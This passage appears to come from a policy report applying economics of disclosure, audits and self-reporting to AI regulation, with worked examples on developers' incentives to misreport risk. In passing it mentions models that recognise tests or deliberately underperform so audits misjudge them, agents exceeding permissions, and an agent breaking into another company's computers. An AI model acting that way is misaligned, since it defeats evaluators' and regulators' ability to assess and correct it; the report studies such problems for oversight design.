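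This comparison supports the theory but has only 24 observations in the yellow group. Turbulent markets also tend to stay turbulent, so a bank with several recent exceptions could go on to have more even if it reported honestly. The difference remained after the study adjusted for quarter and bank, which accounts for market-wide turbulence but not for shocks specific to one bank's investments.

Evidence from bank lending is similar. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual German loans to study what happened when banks could base capital requirements on their own models. The banks systematically underreported risk, especially those that gained most from doing so. A working-paper version, which makes use of the change's staged introduction, finds that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans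 made under the new approach defaulted more often than others, although the rules treated them as safer. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew they were riskier.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, detected bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for losses. Several banks often share one loan, and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Among banks sharing a loan, those with less capital reported lower risk. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison only if several organisations assessed the same model.

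On the whole, the banks behaved more like Sobel's opportunists than like people who report as truthfully as a quota allows. They underreported most when capital was scarce, which was when supervisors most needed accurate figures. AI developers differ from banks in several ways, but a company that is short of money or about to lose a race with a competitor may face a similar temptation.

### Disasters too rare for a record

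Bank supervisors could detect underreporting because they had a new result every trading day and were checking a claim about fairly common losses. An AI regulator worries most about catastrophes that may never have happened. If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n trials without a disaster, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 3/n. To rule out a one-in-a-thousand risk at that confidence level, it needs about 3,000 trials without a disaster.

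Even the banks' data could not support a claim of that kind. A year of 250 trading days without an exception rules out only daily exception rates above 1.2%, and it would take 12 such years to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. If a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe, that record rules out only catastrophe rates above 26% per model.

When accidents are rare, developers also lose the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a high-risk model in the release example causes damage of 30,000 one time in a thousand, instead of 120 one time in four. The expected damage is still 30, so the regulator's best decisions don't change. But if the regulator learns that a report was false only when an accident happens, a developer that calls all its models "low-risk" would get through ten releases undetected 99.7% of the time, compared with 46% in the original example.

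A developer caught lying still loses the regulator's trust forever, but a lie may never be discovered. The calculation from the start of this section shows how patient the developer must then be to report honestly.

| Chance that a lie comes to light | Lowest weight on the next model (d) at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.993 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9993 |

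No company is likely to be as patient as the last row requires, because its leaders may leave within a few years and a competitor may overtake it sooner.

The figure of 3,000 trials assumes a standard of 95% confidence, which the regulator doesn't always need. Suppose a high-risk model fails one trial in a thousand and a low-risk model never fails. If the regulator starts with a 0.3 probability that the model is high-risk, it needs 539 clean trials to lower that probability to 0.2, at which point it can permit free release. If it starts at 0.5, it needs 1,386. The number depends on how suspicious the regulator was at the start and on how harmful a mistake would be.

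Developers can also run far more trials than banks. A widely used model may complete thousands of tasks in minutes, so regulators could bound the rate of failures per task fairly tightly. But the 3/n rule assumes that every failure is detected. If only half are, the bound doubles to 6/n and the regulator needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can take months to notice what their agents have done. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which a disaster would happen, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. And if each model's risk is independent of its predecessor's, clean trials of one model cannot replace trials of the next.

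A regulator could instead ask developers to predict more frequent events, as bank supervisors do with daily losses. A developer might forecast how often its agents will exceed their permissions in 100,000 tasks, and the regulator could compare the forecast with the logs. These comparisons would expose a developer that consistently understated ordinary failures, but they would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a developer can predict common failures accurately and still be wrong, or dishonest, about the rarest ones.

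## Checkable evidence and the meaning of silence

A good record takes many rounds to build and is weak evidence about disasters that have never happened. A regulator can learn faster from evidence it can check at once. *Hard evidence* is information that a developer can withhold but cannot forge. Any developer can claim that its model is safe, but only one whose model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests can produce genuine results showing that it did.

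Checkable evidence solves the problem in the release example without fines or a duty to disclose. Suppose every developer of a low-risk model can prove that it is low-risk, and no developer of a high-risk model can. The low-risk developers show their proof and get free release. The regulator concludes that any developer without proof has a high-risk model, and requires safeguards. Both sides average 8.2, as they would if the regulator knew each model's risk.

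Many claims about safety are too vague to be hard evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. AI companies' safety frameworks contain many claims like the doctor's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded like that.

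### Why silence should give a developer away

The same reasoning works when evidence comes in degrees. In a simple example, each model has a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest and all scores are equally likely. Every developer knows its model's score, can prove it for free and wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible.

If all developers stayed silent, the regulator would estimate every score at 0.5, so those with scores above 0.5 would do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, the developers who are still silent average 0.25, so those above 0.25 have a reason to disclose too. The average then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to disclose. Economists call this *unravelling*.

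Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes of apples who cannot lie about the contents. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, it must hold exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that doesn't need successive rounds. No developer will accept an estimate below its true score, because it could reveal the score instead. A regulator that reasons correctly is right on average, so if it underestimates no developer, it can't overestimate any either.

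If this argument held in practice, a law against false statements would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. But the argument depends on several conditions. Each developer must have a score, and the regulator must know that it has one. Disclosure must be free, and scores must be impossible to forge. The regulator must also assume the worst that is consistent with what it has seen. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

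| What changes | Developers with scores that stay silent | Regulator's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only those scoring 0 | 0 |
| Half of developers have no score | Those scoring below 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disclosure costs the developer 0.1 | Those scoring below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half of regulators assume that silent developers are average | Those scoring below 0.33 | 0.5 if trusting, 0.17 if suspicious |

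If developers can easily forge scores, the scores are again no more credible than unverified claims, unless the regulator can expose and punish false ones.

### Developers with nothing to show

The second row comes from a model by Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), in which the informed side sometimes has no information. Suppose 100 developers have a test result and 100 do not, and nobody can prove that they have no result. Developers with scores below some cutoff t will hide among the untested. A developer scoring exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the regulator's estimate after silence must equal t. The 100 untested developers average 0.5, and the 100t that are hiding a result average t/2. The cutoff therefore solves

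(100 × 0.5 + 100t × t/2) / (100 + 100t) = t,

which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of the 141 silent developers, 41 are hiding a bad result. The other 100 suffer for it, because the regulator estimates their scores at 0.41 when they really average 0.5.

Fewer developers benefit from this excuse when testing is common. If only one developer in ten had no result, the cutoff would fall to 0.24. Inconclusive tests have the same effect as missing ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, so buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so developers have a plausible reason for having nothing to report.

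In the release example, how much silence protects a dangerous model depends on the regulator's prior. At a prior of 0.3, the regulator requires safeguards for every silent developer. If half of low-risk developers can prove their type, the public averages 6.1, halfway between 4 and 8.2. At 0.1, the regulator permits free release after silence unless more than five in nine low-risk developers can prove their type. Below that share, high-risk developers lose nothing by staying silent.

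Being able to hide bad results can also make risky development more attractive. Suppose the regulator assigns a score of 0.41 to any model whose developer stays silent, and a developer has an even chance of getting a test result. One training method always produces a model that scores 0.45. Another produces a model that scores 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, which is worse on average. The developer can expect the regulator to assign 0.43 on average under the first method and 0.51 under the second, because it will publish a 0.8 and withhold a 0. A regulator that foresaw this would assign silent developers' models an even lower score.

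Milgrom says that full disclosure requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which regulators often can't do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the US government, which ordered its agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial recognition system, and added it after academic researchers pointed out the omission. The researchers could notice it because the agency was using the system on travellers. It would have been much harder for them to notice a missing test of an internal AI model.

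### Costly disclosure and trusting readers

A developer with a good result may still have reasons not to publish it. Guha and colleagues note that disclosure can help competitors and show adversaries how to manipulate a system. If the harm to the developer from publishing is equivalent to losing 0.1 points of its score, a developer scoring 0.15 would end up with 0.05 by publishing, so it would rather stay silent and let the regulator estimate its score at 0.1. Confidential reporting to the regulator could reduce this harm and leave fewer developers silent.

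Unravelling also fails if readers are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a two-person laboratory game in which senders could withhold information but not lie about it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough about what was missing. Senders' predictions of receivers' reactions were accurate on average, so withholding was a reasonable choice. A regulator that seldom learns how dangerous a silent developer's model was gets little of the feedback that might correct its excessive trust.

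In the last row of the table, a developer that can't tell whether its regulator is trusting or suspicious stays silent if its score is below a third. Silent developers have an average score of 0.17, but a trusting regulator estimates their average at 0.5.

Readers can also make poor use of the evidence they receive. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, ran an experiment with 330 online participants, who each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

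Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was true but incomplete, because a third of the lemons scored high on accuracy in outside tests but performed badly in use. A final group of 30 saw nine lemons and one good system, along with the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one.

The accuracy label did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. With three lemons, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than people without labels, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine, there was no clear improvement. The label was then a poor guide to quality, because only one in four systems with high accuracy scores was good, compared with seven in eight with three lemons. People with full information got about three more answers right out of ten, but they delegated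 only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

The experimenters decided what to disclose, so these results don't show whether real sellers would volunteer information. They do suggest that a true but partial result can help a reader, and that it helps least when bad systems are common. The participants were members of the public making small bets, whereas a regulator would have specialists and more time.

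### The choice not to test

In the analysis so far, chance decides which developers have test results. In reality, developers choose whether to test, and a law requiring them to publish results can affect that choice. Suppose a developer must pay 0.05 for a test to learn its score, and the regulator can't see whether it has tested.

If the law requires developers to publish every test result, and they obey it, a developer is silent only if it has not tested. The regulator therefore estimates a silent developer's score at 0.5. A developer that tested would also get 0.5 on average but would have to pay for the test, so no developer tests.

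Without the law, a developer could test in secret, publish any score above 0.5 and hide the rest. If the regulator still estimated silent developers at 0.5, the developer would average 0.625, which is well worth the cost of the test, so every developer would test. The regulator would then realise that silent developers were hiding bad results and lower its estimate for them, which would lead more developers to publish, until all of them did. Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). A duty to disclose without a duty to test can leave the public knowing less than it would with no duty at all.

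Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) points out that voluntary disclosure can lead sellers to spend too much on acquiring information. In the example, every developer pays 0.05 for a test that doesn't raise its average estimate. The money is well spent only if the results lead to better decisions, such as putting safeguards on the right models.

The release example suggests when a publication rule is likely to discourage testing. Suppose developers don't know their model's type until they test it, a free test reveals it for certain, and they must publish the result. Both sides then get the same average payoffs as under cheap talk if the developers don't test, and the same as under full knowledge if they do.

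When the regulator is suspicious, with a prior of 0.3, developers have good reason to test, because only a good result gets them free release. When the regulator is trusting, with a prior of 0.1, a test can only hurt developers, and the public loses 2.4 if they avoid it. A developer loses only 0.6 on average by testing, so it would still test if what it learned was worth more than that, for example because it could find and fix faults before customers did.

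The regulator could threaten to require safeguards on any untested model. At a prior of 0.1, a developer that believed the threat would test, since it would get 9.4 instead of 4. But if the developer still did not test, the regulator would do better to permit free release, worth 7 to the public, than to require safeguards, worth 4. The threat therefore works only if the regulator can commit to it, which is an argument for putting a duty to test into law. Such a duty would also remove the excuse in Dye's model that a silent developer may have no result, because every developer would be expected to have one.

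California's SB 53 comes close to requiring disclosure without requiring testing, because developers only have to run the tests they promise in their own frameworks, which they can change.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how openly AI companies change these frameworks. He collected the published versions from the twelve companies that had issued a framework and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He counted a material change as silent unless a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that that particular commitment had changed and in which direction.

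In the eight pairs for which the company had published such an account, 64% of the 392 material changes were undisclosed by this strict standard. The share falls to 30% under a more lenient standard, which counts a change as disclosed if the account mentions at least the general kind of commitment affected. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies were less open about these changes than about improvements.

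| Type of change | Number in the eight pairs | Silent by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |

Some of the changes made commitments harder to check. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of acceleration. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have compared a measured rate with the old figure, but the new version gives no figure.

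Most of the old and new texts are public, so a patient reader can find the changes without the company's help, but it is hard to know where to look. Most companies' accounts don't mention every commitment, and silence about one may mean that it hasn't changed. A reader can't assume that every omitted commitment was weakened, just as the regulator in Dye's model can't assume that every silent developer is hiding a bad result. A redline removes this uncertainty by marking every change. In the one redlined pair that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's other accounts didn't mention two of them.

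California requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a complete list of changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can compare the list with the text.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human to code the changes, and AI models did the first pass and the reliability checks. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. In a sample of fifty cases, two other models put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's final codes. The study also does not show that companies hid changes on purpose, since staff may simply describe the improvements they are proud of.

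### When a test result is hard evidence

A genuine score can still mislead if the developer chose which score to publish. In the first section, all low-risk models and half of high-risk ones passed the outside test, and a pass justified free release. Now suppose that a high-risk model has an even chance of passing each time it takes the test, and that the developer can secretly retake it once. Then 22.5 of 30 high-risk models pass, along with all 70 low-risk ones. The probability that a passing model is high-risk rises from 0.18 to 0.24, so the regulator should require safeguards even for models that pass, which makes the test useless. Developers therefore need to fix the test, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial.

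Choosing among tests causes the same problem. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs ten independent tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, its best three average 0.82, while all ten average 0.5. A regulator can allow for this if it knows there were ten tests, but will badly overestimate the typical score if it thinks there were only three.

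Someone outside the company must also be able to check the result. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures to American food labels, which regulators long ago stopped checking through random sampling. US government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Checking an AI model's result means running the same test on the same version with the same settings and safeguards, often enough to allow for variation between runs. If only the developer has access, outsiders cannot verify its published score, however precise it looks.

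Publishing the test questions would make replication easier, but developers could then train their models to answer them, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. An outside body could keep the questions secret and run the test itself, but the regulator would have to trust that body.

A result that outsiders can reproduce is still hard evidence only of what the test measures. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a third of the lemons had high accuracy scores that were real. A model that recognises a test may also behave well whenever the test is repeated, so replication would confirm the score without showing how the model behaves in real use. A result also covers only the version tested, so it stops being hard evidence about an internal model once the company retrains that model.

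## Random audits, penalties and leniency for those who report

Repeating a developer's tests takes time and specialists, and few regulators will have enough of either to check every report. Checking a few may be enough to keep developers honest in all their reports, provided they cannot predict which ones the regulator will check and lose enough when a check exposes a false one.

### Checking some reports at random

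Economists use the term *costly state verification* for cases where one side knows a fact and the other can learn it only through an expensive check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm whose insiders alone know what a project has earned. If each kind of report must either always or never lead to an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary bond. The firm pays investors a fixed sum and is not audited unless it says it cannot pay. That claim would save the firm money if it were false, so it always leads to an audit.

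Random audits can deter lying with fewer audits than checking every claim. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, and owes investors 70 after a good year and 50 after a bad one. In a good year, an honest firm keeps 30. If it falsely claims a bad year, it keeps 50, or nothing if an audit exposes the lie. Auditing 40% of bad-year claims cuts the average payoff from lying to 30, the same as from honesty, so auditing the other 60% is unnecessary. Townsend notes that harsher penalties can let the audit rate fall towards zero but not reach it, because with no audits nothing deters cheating.

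In the release example, a regulator needs to audit only "low-risk" reports, since no developer gains by falsely admitting to high risk. Suppose it audits a share q of them, and a developer that it catches lying must add safeguards and pay a fine of F. A developer with a high-risk model gets 4 by telling the truth. By lying, it gets 10 if nobody audits it and 4 − F if somebody does, for an average of 10 − q(6 + F). Telling the truth therefore pays when

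q ≥ 6 / (6 + F).

If an audit costs the public 1 and the public gets no benefit from fines, the results are as follows.

| Fine | Lowest audit rate that keeps reports honest | Public's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 7.85 |
| 20 | 23% | 8.04 |
| 54 | 10% | 8.13 |

With a fine of 54, the public gets nearly the 8.2 that it would get if the regulator knew every model's type.

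Audits often miss false reports, and the regulator must then raise the audit rate in proportion. If an audit catches only half of false reports, the regulator must audit 20% of "low-risk" reports when the fine is 54. With a fine of 6, it must audit all of them, and no audit rate is high enough if audits catch fewer than half.

Staff shortages also limit the audit rate. A regulator with one audit team and ten "low-risk" reports a year can audit 10% of them, so a fine of 54 is enough. With twenty reports, the fine has to rise to 114. If the law doesn't allow that, the regulator can make a "low-risk" report less valuable to the developer. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides something among several agents but can audit only some of them. The best rule combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ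 from the ideal ones. In the release example, the regulator could keep the fine at 54 with a 5% audit rate by requiring some safeguards even on "low-risk" models, enough to reduce their developers' payoff from 10 to about 6.8.

### What a capped fine can deter

The formula also applies to dollar amounts. If a developer gains G from a false report, and an audit takes away that gain and adds a fine of F, the audit rate must be at least G/(G + F). California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Nobody has published an estimate of what a developer would gain from a false report, so the gains in this table are assumptions.

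| Developer's gain from a false report | Audit rate needed | Audit rate needed if audits catch half of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9% | 18% |
| $1 million | 50% | 100% |
| $10 million | 91% | No rate is enough |
| $100 million | 99% | No rate is enough |

At an audit rate of 10%, the maximum fine deters only lies that would gain a developer about $111,000 or less. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so avoiding a short delay to a major release could be worth more than the fine.

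The table also assumes that the audit happens before the developer has gained anything. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its risk summary on the day it releases a model, so an audit would probably come later. If a developer had already made $5 million from a false report worth $10 million, it would still be $4 million ahead after paying the fine, so no audit rate could deter it.

However, the formula counts only the fine, and a developer that lies might lose more than that. A court might count several false statements as several violations, victims might sue, customers might leave, and the regulator might stop believing the developer. In the reputation example, where the next model had a weight of 0.9 relative to the current one, losing the regulator's trust left the developer 37.8 worse off. Because that loss works like a fine, an audit rate of about 14% would keep such a developer honest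 even if the legal penalty were zero. A low cap therefore matters most for a developer that doesn't expect to need the regulator's trust again, or that has one model worth far more than the rest.

### Companies that cannot pay

Limited liability prevents a regulator from replacing audits with ever higher fines, because a company can lose no more than it has. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) suggests interpreting the highest possible fine as the offender's wealth. To deter a developer with assets of 6, a regulator must audit it half the time, while a developer with assets of 54 needs an audit only one time in ten. A regulator that audited all companies equally often would therefore either waste audits on rich companies or fail to deter poor ones.

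Limited liability weakens lawsuits after a catastrophe much more than it weakens audits. Suppose the high-risk model in the release example causes damage of 30,000 one time in a thousand. A court would have to charge the developer at least 6,000 after an accident to make it prefer safeguards. If the developer owns only 100, it expects to pay at most 0.1 on average, far less than the 6 it gains from free release. But audits don't depend on an accident happening, so with a fine of 100, the regulator could deter the same developer by auditing about 6% of "low-risk" reports.

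### When audits make mistakes

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform, so even a competent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion. The regulator must audit more often if dangerous models pass, and it penalises honest developers if safe models fail.

Suppose an audit wrongly fails 2% of low-risk models. An honest developer of a low-risk model loses 0.12 on average whether the fine is 54 with a 10% audit rate or 6 with a 50% audit rate. The larger fine would fall on only one low-risk developer in 500, compared with one in 100 for the smaller fine, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

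Kaplow and Shavell point out that if the scheme works, everyone with something to admit has admitted it, so the only people punished for false reports are innocent. In the release example, every model reported as low-risk that failed an audit would really be low-risk. An official who understood this might hesitate to impose the fine, but developers would start lying if they expected officials to waive it. Allowing a second test before punishment would help if the two tests were unlikely to both be wrong about the same model.

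### A regulator that skips its audits

So far, we have assumed that the regulator always carries out the audits it announces. But if the announcement makes every developer honest, each audit costs 1 and finds nothing. A regulator that can change its mind after receiving the reports would prefer to skip the audits and save the money. Developers that expect this will lie, which makes audits worthwhile again.

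In the resulting equilibrium, about 10% of high-risk developers lie. Out of 100 models, about 73 are reported as "low-risk", and about three of those reports, or one in 24, are false. Each false report that an audit exposes gains the public 24, because the public gets 4 with safeguards and −20 with free release. An audit therefore gains 1 on average, which equals its cost, so the regulator is willing to audit some reports and leave others. It audits just often enough that high-risk developers do equally well by lying or telling the truth.

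| | Audit rate | High-risk developers that lie | Public's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed regulator, fine of 6 | 50% | None | 7.85 |
| Committed regulator, fine of 54 | 10% | None | 8.13 |
| No commitment, fine of 6 | 50% | 10% | About 7.5 |
| No commitment, fine of 54 | 10% | 10% | About 7.5 |

If the regulator doesn't commit to audits in advance, a higher fine doesn't reduce lying. The regulator just audits less often, and one "low-risk" report in 24 is false either way, so the public gains nothing. A legislature that raised penalties without making sure that audits took place might therefore see no fall in false reports.

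The problem is worse when audits are expensive or high-risk models are rare. If an audit cost 3 instead of 1, a third of developers with high-risk models would lie, and the public's average payoff would be 5.8, compared with 7.99 under a committed 10% audit rate and a fine of 54. If an audit still cost 1 but only 10% of models were high-risk, 39% of their developers would lie, because the regulator would have less reason to suspect any given report. If fewer than one model in 24 were high-risk, the regulator would never audit, and every developer with a high-risk model would lie.

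Tax authorities face the same problem. Di Porto and co-authors fitted a model of it to Italian audit data to estimate what a country loses when its enforcement doesn't follow a policy set in advance. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can achieve as much as it would with full commitment by handing audit policy to a manager and rewarding the manager according to publicly observable totals. It cannot achieve as much by keeping control and committing itself to the same totals.

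A legislature could require audits of a fixed share of AI developers' reports and give a separate office money that it can spend only on those audits. The office could choose the reports by public lottery, so that outsiders could count the audits. Outsiders would find it harder to judge the audits' thoroughness, which depends on the auditors' own incentives.

Letting the regulator keep the fines would also make it more willing to audit. In the release example, if the regulator counted a fine of 54 as a benefit, only about 3% of high-risk developers would lie. But it might then be too quick to find fault, especially if its tests left room for judgement.

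### Audits that encourage opaque algorithms

A developer can also respond to audits by making its models harder to inspect. Suppose an audit catches every false report when the design is clear but only a quarter when it is opaque. At a 10% audit rate and a fine of 54, a developer that lies about a high-risk model gets 4 on average with the clear design and 8.5 with the opaque one, so it would pay up to 4.5 for the opaque design.

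Lambin and Raizonville (2022) model this choice in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*. A firm's algorithm may harm the public, possibly without the firm knowing. The firm decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how explainable to make the algorithm, meaning how easily people can identify its misconduct. The regulator decides how often to audit.

Explainability makes the firm's own checks cheaper, but it may also make the regulator's audits more likely to succeed, so the firm has reasons both to invest in it and to avoid it. If explainability doesn't affect audits, the threat of an audit always leads the firm to make its algorithm more explainable. If it helps auditors a lot but reduces the firm's compliance costs only a little, the firm makes its algorithm less explainable than it would without audits. When the regulator can't detect misconduct in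 the original algorithm at all, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can help or hurt. The regulator may reasonably conclude that a firm with a clear algorithm has probably prevented misconduct, and audit it less. But it may also audit the firm more because those audits are more likely to find something, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism. This punishes firms for being open, and when the effect is strong, mandatory disclosure leads them to make their algorithms less explainable.

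The release example suggests the opposite policy. To deter lies about the opaque design, the regulator would have to audit it at a rate of 40%, four times the rate for the clear one. But if it suspected both developers equally, each audit of the opaque model would expose only a quarter as many lies, so it would audit the clear model if it wanted to find as many lies as possible. The regulator would therefore need a rule that committed it to auditing opaque models more often.

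Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering minimum standards of explainability, or in some cases no audits. They concede that a standard would have to define and measure explainability precisely. Requirements for records are easier to specify than requirements for explainability. A law could require tamper-evident logs for AI agents, which would stop a developer from defeating an audit by keeping poor records.

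The best-performing algorithms are often the hardest to explain, so developers don't always choose opaque ones in order to hide something. The model also allows for customers who value transparency in itself, and a developer that would lose them has less to gain from hiding. Still, the published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), warns that audits may encourage the spread of black-box algorithms. Another reason very high fines can backfire is that they raise the value of hiding. Lambin and Raizonville cite earlier work by Arun Malik that reached the same conclusion about efforts to avoid detection in general.

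### A lower penalty for those who report

A regulator can also save on audits by offering a lower penalty to developers that report their own violations. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers. If it says nothing, the authorities will find out with probability 0.2 and fine it 50, so it expects to pay 10. It would rather report the break-in and pay slightly less than 10.

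Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that a developer that reports a break-in should pay the expected penalty for silence, or slightly less. Developers then still expect to pay about 10 for each break-in, so the lower fine doesn't reduce their incentive to spend on prevention. But the authorities no longer have to audit the developers that report. If 30 of 100 developers report break-ins, a 20% audit rate requires 14 audits instead of 20. Malik independently published a similar analysis in 1993.

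Leniency encourages reporting only if developers who stay silent have a real chance of being caught. If that chance were 2% instead of 20%, a silent developer would expect to pay only 1, so a developer who reported would have to pay less than 1. If the chance were zero, a developer would gain nothing by reporting, even under a complete amnesty.

In practice, reporting also has costs that the regulator doesn't control, such as bad publicity and lawsuits. If these costs total 3, then even with an amnesty the developer would report only if the chance of detection were above 6%. Below that, the authorities would have to improve detection, raise the penalty for silence or reduce the other costs of reporting.

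Developers might also admit to something minor to avoid an investigation of something worse. Kaplow and Shavell show how to prevent this when there are several degrees of harm. With a maximum total penalty of 50, the rule could look like this:

| What the developer reports | What it pays for reporting | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 20% |
| Minor incident | 4 | 13% |
| Serious incident | 10 | 0 |

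A developer with a serious incident expects to pay 10 whichever report it files, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator most often audits the reports that disclose the least. It might still investigate a serious incident to find out what went wrong, but it wouldn't need to investigate to keep developers honest.

*Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) describes two further benefits, which Robert Innes identified. A firm that reports harm always cleans it up, whereas a firm that keeps quiet does so only if it is caught. Firms that plan to report also waste less money on avoiding detection. Both benefits could matter for AI, because a developer that reports a break-in can help the victim repair the damage, and one that expects to report has less reason to keep poor logs.

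The theory assumes that offenders know what they have done. Leniency could not have led Anthropic to report the false tip in Philadelphia earlier, because Anthropic hadn't noticed what its model had done. A developer could also monitor its agents less so that it had less to report. To prevent this, the penalty for failing to report would have to cover incidents that a careful developer would have noticed.

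### Whether leniency improves conduct

A lower fine for those who report can weaken deterrence if offenders later learn more about their chances of getting caught. Feess and Sarel (2021), in *Optimal Fine Reductions for Self-Reporting*, explain that offenders can wait and report only if detection becomes more likely than they first expected.

Reducing fines for developers that report break-ins can weaken their incentive to prevent them. Suppose the full fine is 50 and the reduced fine is 10. When a developer decides how carefully to monitor its agents, it thinks the chance of detection after a break-in will turn out to be either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Without leniency, it expects to pay 10 for a break-in. With leniency, it will report if the chance is 35%, since its expected fine for staying silent would be 17.5. If the chance is 5%, it will stay silent and expect to pay 2.5.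 Its average penalty therefore falls to 6.25, which gives it less reason to prevent break-ins. A regulator could limit this effect by offering the reduction only to developers that report promptly, before they can learn how likely detection is.

Even a well-designed scheme doesn't necessarily increase compliance. Rablen and Samuel find that, in an industry with a limited number of firms, self-reporting always makes society better off overall, but the best policy with self-reporting may involve fewer audits and more harm than the best policy without it. This happens in concentrated markets if an audit costs the same whatever the firm's size, and in competitive markets if the cost rises with size. The frontier AI industry is concentrated, but it is unclear how the cost of auditing a developer depends on its size.

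Environmental regulators have long relied on self-reporting. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Britain's Environment Agency both encourage firms to report events such as oil spills. Kaplow and Shavell note that American law on hazardous substances also punishes failure to report a release with fines or prison, separately from any penalty for the release itself. This follows the theory, because firms that stay silent face harsher penalties than firms that report.

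Regulators like such schemes, but there is less evidence that the schemes reduce harm. Rablen and Samuel quote a 2011 review by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, which found that the link between self-reporting and "improving compliance or reducing harm is unclear". A rise in reports can mean that firms are more candid or that they are having more accidents. Firms that volunteer information may have been more careful from the start, in which case comparing them with firms that don't report would overstate the scheme's effect.

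### Safe harbours and near misses in AI

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that someone who meets certain conditions will not face a penalty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends safe harbours for people and organisations that disclose AI risks in good faith. Workshop participants were concerned that a developer, evaluator or government body could face legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before anyone had a way to reduce it. GovAI has proposed a trial of similar protection for companies that report incidents.

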